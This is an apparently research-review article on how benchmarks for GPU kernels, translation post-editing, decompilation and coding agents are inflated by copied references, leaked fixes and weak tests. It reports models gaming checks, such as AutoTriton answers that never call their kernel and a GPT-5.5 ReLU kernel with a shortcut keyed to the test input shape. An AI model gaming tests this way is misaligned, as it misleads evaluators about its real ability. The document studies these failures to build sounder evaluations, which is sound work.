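The simplest check searches the answer's text for required or forbidden words. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained with a rule that gave zero reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released model on KernelBench's single operations and found that about 10% of its answers still used tricks such as never calling the kernel. Bans on words also have gaps, since the PyTorch expression "x @ w" multiplies two matrices with the library's own kernel without naming a function.

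Word bans can also penalize legitimate kernels. Kevin's rules gave zero to any kernel with an error handler, whatever the handler did. Read literally, the ban on PyTorch's neural-network module would also cover the containers for a network's weights. The prompt allowed those containers and Kevin's own kernels used them, so the actual check must have made exceptions.

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a list of permitted calls instead. The function that does the computation may call only the model's kernels and a few utilities that allocate or reshape memory. The check also rejects answers whose kernels only load values and store them again. It should catch all six tricks in the table, but it might also reject a correct kernel for an operation that only moves data, such as transposing a matrix.

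Liu and colleagues record which Triton kernels the GPU executes while each answer runs, and mark the answer wrong if there are none. They check both PyTorch modes, training and evaluation, because one answer had skipped its kernel in training mode. This catches answers whose kernel is in a branch that never runs, but an answer can still pass by running a single trivial kernel.

They call this behaviour *lazy optimization*. One answer used a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. On chains of operations, AutoTriton matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 30.6% of problems but reached 1.2 times its speed on only 9.2%. Liu and colleagues address this by measuring how the running time divides among the operations and rewarding the model for working on the slow ones. A user who wants a faster program may be right to keep a well-tuned library convolution, but a program that keeps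 it is poor evidence that the model can write such a convolution itself.

Runtime attribution goes further by identifying whose kernels account for the measured time. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. An answer gets credit for speed only if the evaluator can trace the measured time to the submitted kernel, which may still use low-level building blocks. The benchmark restricts answers that spread work over several parallel queues because the evaluator cannot yet reliably observe that work, even though using several queues can be a legitimate way to gain speed. Precompiled code needs manual review.

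CANN Bench's scoring shows why denying credit for speed isn't enough. A correct answer exactly as fast as the existing implementation scores 75 points out of 100. If a disguised call to that implementation lost only its speed points, it would keep 50 points for compiling and being correct.

The same library call can be legitimate in one task and a violation in another. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, give the example of a library routine for addition. If the task is to write an addition kernel, calling the routine hands over the whole job. If the task is to write a matrix multiplication and the rules let the library add a constant at the end, the call is fine. Their audit therefore starts from a written contract for each task and then runs two tests for forbidden library work:

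- It replaces the result of a suspect library call with random noise and checks whether the final output changes. If it does, the answer depends on that call. This is the logic of a corrupted reference, applied to a running program instead of a prompt, and a kernel that only copies PyTorch's result can't hide from it.
- It records the kernels that run on the GPU and compares them with 23,666 known names from two NVIDIA libraries. This catches calls that bypass PyTorch, but not calls to a library missing from the list.

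Li and colleagues used the audit to assess six existing checkers on 716 answers. Of the answers that a checker accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the checker. The checkers also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the 172 answers that passed the audit. None of these figures is a rate of copying, because an answer could also fail for wrong outputs or misleading timing, and the collection includes answers that the researchers constructed as controls.

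The audit is so strict that when Li and colleagues used it to select answers for 232 tasks, it approved an answer for only 62 of them (26.7%). At most 3.2% of the approved answers were unsafe, compared with 15.1% to 40.5% of the answers that existing checkers selected, but those checkers covered 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks.

### Why GPT-5.5's speedup disappeared

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5's average speed on KernelBench fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's under a stricter protocol. Under this protocol, none of the seven models they tested matched PyTorch on average. The drop can't all be attributed to copying, because two of the protocol's changes have little to do with copying.

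One was a fairer timing baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and a setting called TF32 lets ordinary 32-bit programs use them at slightly lower precision. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with TF32 off, so an answer that turned it on looked much faster, although any PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code.

The other change was a wider set of test inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench draws five random inputs of one fixed shape. These inputs usually contain only numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested each answer on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

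They scored the models with each change separately and with both together. On chains of operations, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the wider tests lowered it to 0.85×. On single operations, the wider tests alone lowered its score from 1.37× to 1.17×, and adding the new baseline lowered it to 0.90×. Across all seven models, 21.2% of the problems were affected only by the baseline, 11.6% only by the tests and 2.4% by both.

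Neither change touched the prompt or the answers, so the PyTorch program was available for the model to copy throughout. The new baseline also can't separate copies from original work, because an answer's speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the answer's time. If TF32 halves PyTorch's time on a problem, every answer to that problem loses half its speedup, whether copied or written from scratch.

A test in BF16, a 16-bit number format, supports this reading. PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default in BF16, so an answer gains no speed by switching them on. GPT-5.5 reached a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations in this test, mostly by combining several steps into one kernel.

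The wider tests did expose cheating, but it exploited the code that generates the test inputs rather than PyTorch's solution. For ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel, then added a shortcut that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact shape used in the test. This gave the right answer because all the test inputs were positive, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and it ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The model could do this because KernelBench's prompt includes the input-generating code as well as the PyTorch solution.

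Zhang and colleagues then had two models review the 453 answers that still beat PyTorch under the stricter protocol. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four as cheating. When the researchers removed the test inputs and configuration from those prompts and generated new answers, the shortcuts were gone. But there were only four cases, and some of the shortcuts might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original prompts.

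Removing this information from every prompt would also slow legitimate kernels. In one problem, GPT-5.5 used the known channel count, 64, to fix a loop's length in advance, which helped its kernel reach a 2.2× speedup. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the shapes in the main prompt and varied only the values in the hidden tests.

Their review was not designed to find reuse of library kernels. They instructed the reviewing models to accept any answer that correctly implemented the computation, and one of the showcased GPT-5.5 answers uses NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. It is still unknown how much of the 0.88× comes from the model's kernels and how much from the library's.

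## Drafts to be corrected: translation and decompilation

Some references, unlike gcc's assembly and KernelBench's PyTorch programs, are flawed drafts that the model has to improve. A model that copies the draft unchanged gets the draft's own score, which can be close to the maximum or close to zero.

### The do-nothing baseline

In *automatic post-editing*, a system receives a text and its machine translation and returns a corrected translation. WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, has run post-editing competitions since 2015. According to the thesis *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019), the official baseline is a "do-nothing" system that leaves every draft unchanged, so the field has published a copy-only score from the start. The competitions' main measure was the translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits that separate an output from a human-corrected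 version, relative to length, so a lower score is better.

As drafts improved, leaving them unchanged became harder to beat. In *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018), post-editing gained almost 10 BLEU points on drafts from older, phrase-based systems, but results on drafts from neural networks were weak for systems across the competition. A year later, the system in *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) gained 0.46 BLEU points. In 2023, no system improved on the English–Marathi drafts.

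Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a 1,000-word draft has 50 wrong words. An editor that fixes half of them but spoils 3% of the other 950 removes 25 errors and adds about 28. The measure also favours the draft because the human correctors started from it and kept most of its wording, so a good paraphrase counts as several errors.

For the 2025 competition, the organizers supplied 6,000 translations in six language pairs, most of them by language models, with automatic estimates of their quality and of where the errors were. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, scored each output by its change in COMET, a neural network's estimate of translation quality. An unchanged draft scores exactly 0, and four of the six submissions did worse than that. The organizers also reported how much quality each system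 gained for the amount it edited:

gain-to-edit ratio = change in COMET ÷ TER between the draft and the output

| System | Change in COMET | Gain-to-edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: new translations | +0.020 | 0.016 |
| Runner-up: corrections by an OpenAI model | +0.003 | 0.006 |
| Unchanged draft | 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| Gemma 3 27B, translating from scratch | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, editing the draft | 0.000 | −0.001 |
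| Other four submissions | −0.006 to −0.011 | −0.007 to −0.033 |

The winning entry, described in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025), chose the best of several new translations by different models instead of correcting the drafts. Padmanabhan's other entry, which replaced only the marked errors, came last.

Gemma's two rows come from the organizers' baselines. The reference gap is zero, but Gemma did use the draft. On English–Icelandic, it gained about as much from scratch (0.008) as from the draft (0.007). But its gain-to-edit ratio was 0.005 from scratch and 0.026 from the draft, so it must have kept far more of the draft's wording when it was given the draft.

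The ratio should be reported with the total gain, since a system that corrected only one comma per page could have the highest ratio. WMT's 2026 edition has no correction task. Its third task is instead detecting error-free segments (WMT, 2026).

Telling a model what is wrong with a draft may not help either. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven open models revise their own translations using comments from an evaluating model. Average quality on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET, fell from 83.46 to 82.13. A second pass without comments improved quality slightly.

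Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, found an easy way to check whether a model's edits help. They trained a small Gemma model to correct English–Sinhala translations, then added an adjustable penalty for every word that departs from the draft. The model edits freely without the penalty and copies the draft when the penalty is large. On literary texts, TER (lower is better) fell steadily from 25.84 to 24.97 as the penalty rose, ending at the unedited draft's score. This means the edits that each increase suppressed were harmful on balance.

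On a set of much worse drafts, with a TER of 59.19, free editing lowered the error rate to 56.89 and a moderate penalty lowered it to 55.21. Here the model had learned some useful edits and some harmful ones. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human corrections in the training data caused the failure on literary texts, because a model trained on English–Marathi improved drafts of similar quality.

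### One model, with and without the draft

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B, translate literary texts in seven language pairs. Each model then revised the other's translation segment by segment, given the source and the whole draft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the errors, and their number and severity determined a score out of 100.

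| Model | From scratch | Draft it received, unchanged | After one revision | Reference gap | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 85.7 | 75.9 | +11.1 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 83.1 | −2.6 | +18.3 |

Qwen's score of 75.9, taken alone, makes it look like a much better translator than it is. The draft it received had already scored 85.7, and Qwen made it worse. DeepSeek greatly improved its draft, but the result scored lower than its own translation from scratch. The reference gap and the gain over the draft have opposite signs in both rows, so an evaluator needs both measures.

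Tan and colleagues also paid professional translators to assess models' revisions of their own drafts. DeepSeek-V3's overall score rose by 7.8 points and GPT-5.2's by 5.6, but their scores for accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.2. Most of the improvement was in style and terminology. (In a smaller side-by-side comparison, translators preferred DeepSeek's revisions on accuracy too, so that part of the evidence is mixed.)

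The layout of the prompt can determine how much of a draft a model keeps. When GPT-4o revised its own draft one segment at a time, it changed 17.7% of the words and its score rose by 2.5 points. When it revised a whole document at once, it changed 1.2% of the words and its score fell by 0.9 points.

None of these scores measure how many of a draft's errors remain after correction. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, using two older models, Llama 13B and GPT-3.5. Llama translated English software documentation into German, and professional translators marked the wrong words. Both models then translated 490 test sentences from scratch and also corrected Llama's drafts without seeing the marks.

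| | Llama 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the unchanged draft | 28.92 | 28.92 |
| BLEU from scratch | 29.83 | 38.61 |
| BLEU when correcting the draft | 29.79 | 39.09 |
| Marked errors left in place | 92.7% | 23.3% |
| Unmarked words changed | 1.8% | 15.9% |

Llama left nearly all the errors in place, but it had made those errors itself and might have made many of them again without a draft, which weakens the evidence of copying. GPT-3.5's 23.3% is easier to attribute to the draft, although some sentences may lead any model to make the same mistake. Changing a wrong word doesn't always correct it. In the 100 sentences where Llama edited the most marked words, human reviewers judged its corrections right in 32% of cases, or 67% when the prompt showed where the errors were.

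GPT-3.5's reference gap was only 0.48 BLEU, which is probably too small to show that the draft helped. In Lavie and colleagues' data, a difference has to reach 0.87 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

### Recovering source code

Compiling a program discards most of its names and types. A *decompiler* works backwards from the compiled program to source code. Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays produce C-like pseudocode full of placeholders like iVar1 and undefined4. A language model can revise this pseudocode or work directly from the assembly.

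*LLM4Decompile* (2024) introduced models that decompile assembly directly and models that revise the output of Ghidra, an existing decompiler. Given only assembly, the 6.7-billion-parameter model recovered 45.4% of the functions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, well enough to pass their tests. The models that revised Ghidra's output did 16.2% better, which means about 53% if the figure is a relative gain. The two kinds of model were trained differently, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than from Ghidra's draft.

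Pass rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Decompile-Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini passed 13.42% of HumanEval from assembly alone, a retrained LLM4Decompile passed 20.89%, and unedited Ghidra output did about as well as the models. In a 2026 study, unedited Ghidra output passed 81%. Much of this difference may come from how the evaluators compile the code, since Ghidra's output often fails to compile only because its placeholders are undefined. The score for unedited output is therefore valid only for the test set-up that produced it.

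The 2026 study, *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski), tested the same general-purpose model, GLM-5.2, both from assembly alone and with Hex-Rays output to revise. The first three rows of the table give the share of functions that passed the tests supplied with each collection. For the last two, the recovered function had to behave like the original on every input the researchers automatically generated.

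| Functions | GLM-5.2, assembly only | GLM-5.2, revising Hex-Rays | Hex-Rays, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72% | 61% | 86% |
| MBPP (short problems) | 76% | 70% | 87% |
| ExeBench | 64% | 67% | 75% |
| 291 from GitHub libraries | 28% | 71% | 78% |
| 287 with known vulnerabilities | 8% | 25% | 19% |

On GitHub functions, the reference gap is 43 points, but GLM-5.2 would have scored 7 points higher by returning the draft unchanged. Its 71% score is therefore poor evidence that it can decompile real code or improve a decompiler's output. On vulnerable functions, however, it scored 6 points higher than the draft.

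The draft lowered GLM-5.2's score on HumanEval and MBPP, possibly because these problems are well known. A model that has seen them in training may need only a few clues from the assembly to reproduce a solution. Library functions depend on types specific to their project, which a model has to guess without a draft.

Unedited drafts sometimes score very low. *ASAP* (2026) reports that on BringUpBench, 4.8% of Ghidra's decompiled functions ran correctly unedited, and 34.4% did after the paper's system revised them using the assembly. Verbatim copying can't explain this gain of roughly 30 percentage points, though the draft may still have supplied much of the structure.

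Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tested what a model takes from a draft by damaging it. Claude Sonnet 5 first revised Ghidra's output for 20 newly written functions, which it could not have memorized. It then revised versions that replaced each occurrence of a variable with its own random name, so that a loop's counter, limit and increment no longer appeared connected. Only 28% of the links between occurrences survived, about what would be expected by chance.

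The names Claude chose were closer to the original programmer's than chance would predict, and scrambling the draft changed the similarity score by 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.026 to +0.026). So Claude wasn't getting its names from the parts of the draft that Asjad destroyed. It may have drawn on general knowledge of how people name things, or on the arithmetic and loops, which the scrambling left intact. Readability ratings stayed near their maximum throughout, so a reader would have had no warning that the input was nonsense.

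### Measuring closeness to the draft

The usual measures of closeness can give very different scores for the same edit, such as when a model replaces one word near the middle of a ten-word sentence.

- *Edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the output. TER also allows moving a phrase as a single edit. Here there is one edit in ten words, or 0.10.
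- *Overlap of word sequences* is the basis of BLEU. The sentence has seven sequences of four words, and the replaced word appears in four of them, so only 43% survive.
- *Structural comparison* is for programs. It matches their syntax trees, or traces which operations use which values. If a model renames every variable in a draft, the text looks new but the structure is identical.

Structural tools can fail on messy code. Asjad had planned to use one to check whether revised functions still did the same thing, but it couldn't tell good revisions from bad ones in this code. Testing a tool first on pairs of functions whose relationship is known would reveal this problem.

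Liu and colleagues used a simpler indicator, the share of the decompiler's placeholders that each system removed. DeGPT, which edits pseudocode in place and which they ran with a Qwen model, removed 16%. GLM-5.2 removed 40% and LLM4Decompile 98%. A low share suggests that a system stayed close to the draft, but a system can reach a high share by renaming alone.

High similarity to the draft doesn't prove that a model copied it uncritically, because a good editor also leaves correct text alone. On literary texts, Wijesiri and colleagues' Gemma model kept 93.5% of the draft's tokens. Correct copies made up 64.5% of all tokens, and another 29.0% were tokens the model kept but the human correctors had changed. The model made the right change to only 1.2% of all tokens. An overall similarity score would not separate the right copies from the wrong ones, and neither did the model's confidence,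 which averaged 0.95 for both.

Two competent translators will produce similar sentences without seeing each other's work. An evaluator can allow for this by having the model do the task without the draft and measuring how closely its output resembles the draft. Only the additional similarity that appears when the model is given the draft needs explaining.

Like planted errors, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct passages. On the vulnerable functions, DeGPT mostly passed on errors from Ghidra's draft, which already behaved incorrectly in eight of the nine cases where DeGPT's output did. LLM4Decompile mostly introduced new errors, and only 9 of its 73 failures came from the draft.

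### When the draft scores 80 and the model 82

Suppose a decompiler's drafts pass the tests for 80 functions out of 100. Two models revise them, and both end up with 82.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right, output right | 80 | 70 |
| Draft right, output wrong (introduced) | 0 | 10 |
| Draft wrong, output right (fixed) | 2 | 12 |
| Draft wrong, output wrong | 18 | 8 |
| **Score** | **82** | **82** |

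The decompiler's uncorrected drafts would score 80, so only the other 2 points can be evidence that either model improves them. Model A could have scored 82 by copying 98 drafts and fixing two. Model B repaired 12 of the 20 broken functions, which takes much more skill, but it also broke 10 of the 80 that worked. Model A is therefore the better choice unless the user can test every function and fall back on the draft when model B's version fails.

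Neither result is statistically convincing. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as model A's 2 to 0 would occur half the time, and one at least as uneven as model B's 12 to 10 would occur 83% of the time. A model that broke nothing would need at least six fixes to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

Liu and colleagues' results for LLM4Decompile on the GitHub functions look like model B's, but worse. LLM4Decompile repaired 42 of the 77 functions that Ghidra had got wrong and broke 77 of the 214 that Ghidra had got right. The share that behaved correctly fell from 74% to 62%, while the share that compiled rose from 75% to 90%.

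## Coding agents: fixes in bug reports and hints taken from the official solution

A *coding agent* is a language model that can run commands and edit files, and that keeps working until it submits a result. Evaluators put gcc's assembly and the decompilers' drafts into their prompts on purpose, but in tests of coding agents, a reference often gets into the prompt by accident because the person who reported a bug also explained how to fix it.

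### How SWE-bench tests an agent

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request on the website GitHub that the project's developers have since dealt with. The agent gets the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It then submits a *patch*, which is a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of tests that decide the result:

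- tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which show whether the patch broke anything else.

The agent sees neither kind of test, and it solves a task only if every test passes. The developers' fix, called the official or "gold" patch, should pass them all. A script that submitted this patch would score 100%, and a script that changed nothing would score 0%. The copy-only score depends on how much of the official patch the agent can read.

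SWE-bench Verified (2024) contains 500 of the original SWE-bench tasks, which OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers to exclude vague bug reports and unfair tests. SWE-bench Pro (2025) has longer tasks, 731 of them public.

A patch can pass SWE-bench's tests and still be wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) note that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. When they ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Including wrong patches that the full tests also missed, they estimate that the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 6 percentage points too high. Weak tests would cause this inflation even if no agent ever saw a reference, so a study of leaked solutions has to separate it from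 any inflation caused by leaks.

### Solutions in the bug report

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the successes of SWE-agent with GPT-4, then top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Three of the researchers compared each passing patch with the official one and read the bug report and the discussion below it. In 82 of 251 cases (32.67%), the report or its comments outlined the solution. One report about SymPy, a mathematics library, contained the exact code change. In another 78 cases (31.08%), the patch was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but it passed because the tests were too weak.

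The agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once these cases were gone. The counts show where the 8.5 points went.

| Successes counted | Tasks | Share of all 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the benchmark marked as solved | 286 | 12.47% |
| Only those whose logs confirm that all tests passed | 251 | 10.94% |
| Minus those with a solution in the report or comments | 169 | 7.37% |
| Minus those that passed weak tests | 91 | 3.97% |

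Leaked solutions account for about 3.6 points of the drop, weak tests for 3.4, and missing confirmation in the logs for 1.5.

Even the 3.6 points may be an overestimate, because a solution in a comment is a reference only if the agent's prompt included the comments. Aleithan and colleagues treat the comments as part of the agent's input, but OpenAI describes the standard test as giving the agent only the original report.

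Aleithan and colleagues also collected new tasks that had no leaked solutions and dated from after the models' training data ended. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of them. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the leaks, because the new tasks may also be harder and the model can't have memorized their solutions.

Leaked fixes can explain only a small part of today's agents' high scores. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) labelled every sentence of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, excluding comments, and compared the 114 suggested fixes it found with the official patches. Of these, 68 described the complete solution, 29 described part of it, 13 described a different solution and 4 were misleading. An agent that only implemented the complete solutions would solve 68 of the 441 tasks, or about 15%. In *XYEval* (Wu, Li and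 colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90.0% of a sample of tasks from Verified.

### Deleting tasks and redacting reports

Aleithan and colleagues counted every success with a leaked solution as a failure. That is correct only if the agent would have failed all of those tasks without the leak. The alternative is to *redact* the bug report by cutting out only the leaked solution, then run the agent again on the same task.

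Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the bug reports for 20 of them contain a solution. An agent solves 16 of those 20 tasks and 24 of the other 80. When the evaluator removes the solutions from the 20 reports, the agent still solves 12 of those tasks.

| What the evaluator does with the 20 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Counts them as failures | 24 of 100 (24%) |
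| Drops them from the benchmark | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Redacts them and reruns | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The leaked text raised the score by 4 points here, not 16 or 10. Dropping the 20 tasks with leaked text gives a score unaffected by the leak, but the other 80 may be harder, for example because people are more likely to suggest a fix when the bug is simple.

Bruno and colleagues did this kind of redaction on 65 reports from Verified that contained a summary, the faulty behaviour, instructions for reproducing it, its location in the code and a suggested fix. They made eight versions of each report, most with one or more of these parts removed, and repaired any sentence that no longer made sense. Three models (GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) each tried every version three times, for 4,680 runs in all.

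Removing the suggested fix multiplied the odds of success by 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.95). For a bug that an agent fixes 50% of the time, this would lower the success rate to about 39%. Removing the location alone had no significant effect. Removing both multiplied the odds by 0.42, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 30%. The agents did about as well without the instructions for reproducing the bug, which human developers value highly.

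Most bugs are either much easier or much harder than that, so the average effect was smaller. Success fell by 11% when the removed fix had been complete and didn't change when it had been partial. In most cases, then, these agents could find the solution without being given it, and counting all leaked successes as failures would greatly overstate the inflation. GPT-4 in 2024 was a much weaker programmer and may well have needed the leaks more. (A model that remembers the official patch from its training can also do without the leaked text, which would make the effect of redaction look too small.)

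A reference can also save work without changing the score. With both the location and the fix removed, the agents took 7% to 23% more steps and each attempt cost 3% to 39% more, depending on the model.

### False suggestions in the report

Wu and colleagues did the reverse and added a false suggestion. They had a model that could see the official patch write advice pointing to the wrong file, change or cause, in the tone of a user who thinks he knows the problem. They left the bug and the tests unchanged.

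| Model | Verified, original | Verified, false suggestion | Pro, original | Pro, false suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 37.2% |

On Verified, the false suggestion replaced whatever the reporter had suggested, so the drop partly reflects the loss of good advice. Judging by Bruno and colleagues' figures, that loss explains little of the drop. If 15% of reports contain a complete fix and removing it lowers performance on those reports by 11%, the score on the whole benchmark would fall by less than 2 points, compared with the observed drops of 7 to 17.

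These drops don't measure how often agents adopted the proposed fix. An agent may have failed because it made the change the user proposed, or because it ran out of steps after spending time checking the proposal. Only searching the patches for the planted change would distinguish the two. But the results do show that strong agents give considerable weight to a proposed fix even when they have the code and could test it, so they probably use correct fixes too.

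### Names that no agent could guess

Tests can require details that the bug report omits, which gives benchmark builders a reason to deliberately put some of the official solution into the prompt. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the bug report didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that it didn't describe. The audit covered only difficult tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of its 500.

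One of them concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The report is a request for type information in pylint's diagrams. The official patch adds this with a new function, get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, so a correct solution fails if it has no function with that name.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, partly for this reason and partly because models had memorized some of the solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which deals with the problem of names by adding two texts to each report. The *requirements* describe the behaviour that the tests check, and the *interface* lists the new functions and classes, with their locations and inputs. Human engineers wrote both with the official solution at hand, so they count as references.

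The benchmark's own paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly worse in a trial without these additions. It attributes the drop to overly narrow tests that rejected correct solutions. That is plausible, but the models would also do worse if the additions had revealed how to write the code, and the reference gap can't distinguish between the two explanations.

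Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, examined SWE-bench Pro prompts in more detail. They altered the prompts in 17 ways and gave them to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-31B. Daniel Vaughan's 2026 blog post about the study, which has the same main title, lists the largest effects in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen | Gemma |
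|---|---|---|
| Section headers removed | −30.4 | −9.6 |
| Lists turned into running text | −26.6 | −10.8 |
| File references removed | −39.5 | −28.6 |
| Requirements removed | −64.6 | −55.4 |

Any edit to a prompt may lower a model's score a little. The top two changes removed no information, so they can serve as a rough control for the other two. Compared with the version without headers, removing the requirements lowered Qwen's score by about 34 points and Gemma's by about 46.

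Another reason to use this control is that some successes with the full prompt were lucky, which could account for part of every drop in the table, including the one for headers. In Vaughan's figures, the full prompt has a success rate of 100% with three attempts at each task, which suggests that the figures cover only tasks the model had already solved at least once. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, so three more attempts with the same prompt would all fail on about a third of such tasks.

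The requirements have a very large effect even after the comparison with headers, but this doesn't show whether the models were missing a definition of the task or a description of the solution.

### The second retraction

In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers counted 249 in another. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, or prompts that, despite the additions, left out things the tests required. Others had weak tests or a misleading prompt.

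These numbers imply that the best model passed at least 56 broken tasks, since a score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks and only 531 are sound by the smaller count. Weak tests can explain at most about 30 of these, because that review put only about 30 tasks in this category. For the rest, either the model met requirements missing from its prompt, by guessing well or remembering the official patch, or the reviewers were too strict and a competent programmer could have worked out what the tests required.

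### Choosing what to disclose

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (October 2026) treats Pro's additions as one point in a range of possible hints. A prompt with too little information makes the agent guess, and one with too much does part of the task for it. The paper splits hint design into two decisions.

*Selection* decides which identifiers (names of things in a program, such as functions, classes or files) the hint mentions. The paper proposes a rule, DefUse, that picks an identifier only if the official patch defines it and the new tests use it, or the tests define it and the patch uses it. get_annotation would qualify, but a helper function that only the official patch uses would not, because an agent can give its own helper any name or do without one.

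*Projection* determines how much the hint reveals about each identifier, from the bare name to descriptions of what the code does and how. The paper recommends an option in between, a "declaration", which adds to the name whether the identifier is a function, class, variable or file, where it belongs, and, for a function, its *signature* (the list of inputs it takes).

A task from Ansible, a program for configuring computers, shows the difference. The agent has to add a feature that finds a suitable language setting. The declaration gives the function's name (get_best_parsable_locale), the new file it goes in, and its two inputs, one optional. The full hint, thirteen times as long, also names the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

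The tests may check the error, in which case an agent needs to know it. The system command looks more like part of the solution. A builder who wants to keep the error and drop the command has to edit the description sentence by sentence.

### From 10% to 88% on the same tasks

The paper tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with increasing amounts of help on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks for which the DefUse rule selects at least one identifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions after reading the official patch.

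| Hint | Tasks solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.3% |
| Names | 15 | 22.1% |
| Names and kinds (function, class and so on) | 14 | 20.6% |
| Declarations | 20 | 29.4% |
| Names and descriptions | 29 | 42.6% |
| Declarations and descriptions ("all hints") | 49 | 72.1% |
| "Oracle hint" | 60 | 88.2% |

DeepSeek would look like a hopeless programmer from the first row alone and a strong one from the last two. Adding declarations raised its score by 19 points, probably in large part because they supplied specification information. Adding descriptions raised it by another 43 points, but the reason is less clear. The descriptions may have revealed what the tests expected, how the official patch worked, or both.

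The paper does not define the oracle hint. If the hint contains the official patch, as its name suggests, a script could have scored 100% by applying that patch, and DeepSeek's eight failures are mistakes in copying it or in running the tools.

The jump to 72.1% is weaker evidence that the descriptions help than it first appears. In another experiment on the same 68 tasks, DeepSeek got the declarations and both descriptions in a different layout and solved 19 tasks (27.9%) instead of 49. The paper warns against comparing the two rates directly. But if DeepSeek can solve either 28% or 72% of the tasks with similar content, layout or chance made as much difference as the descriptions appear to have made. Khatib and colleagues' results for headers and lists make it more plausible that layout had an effect.

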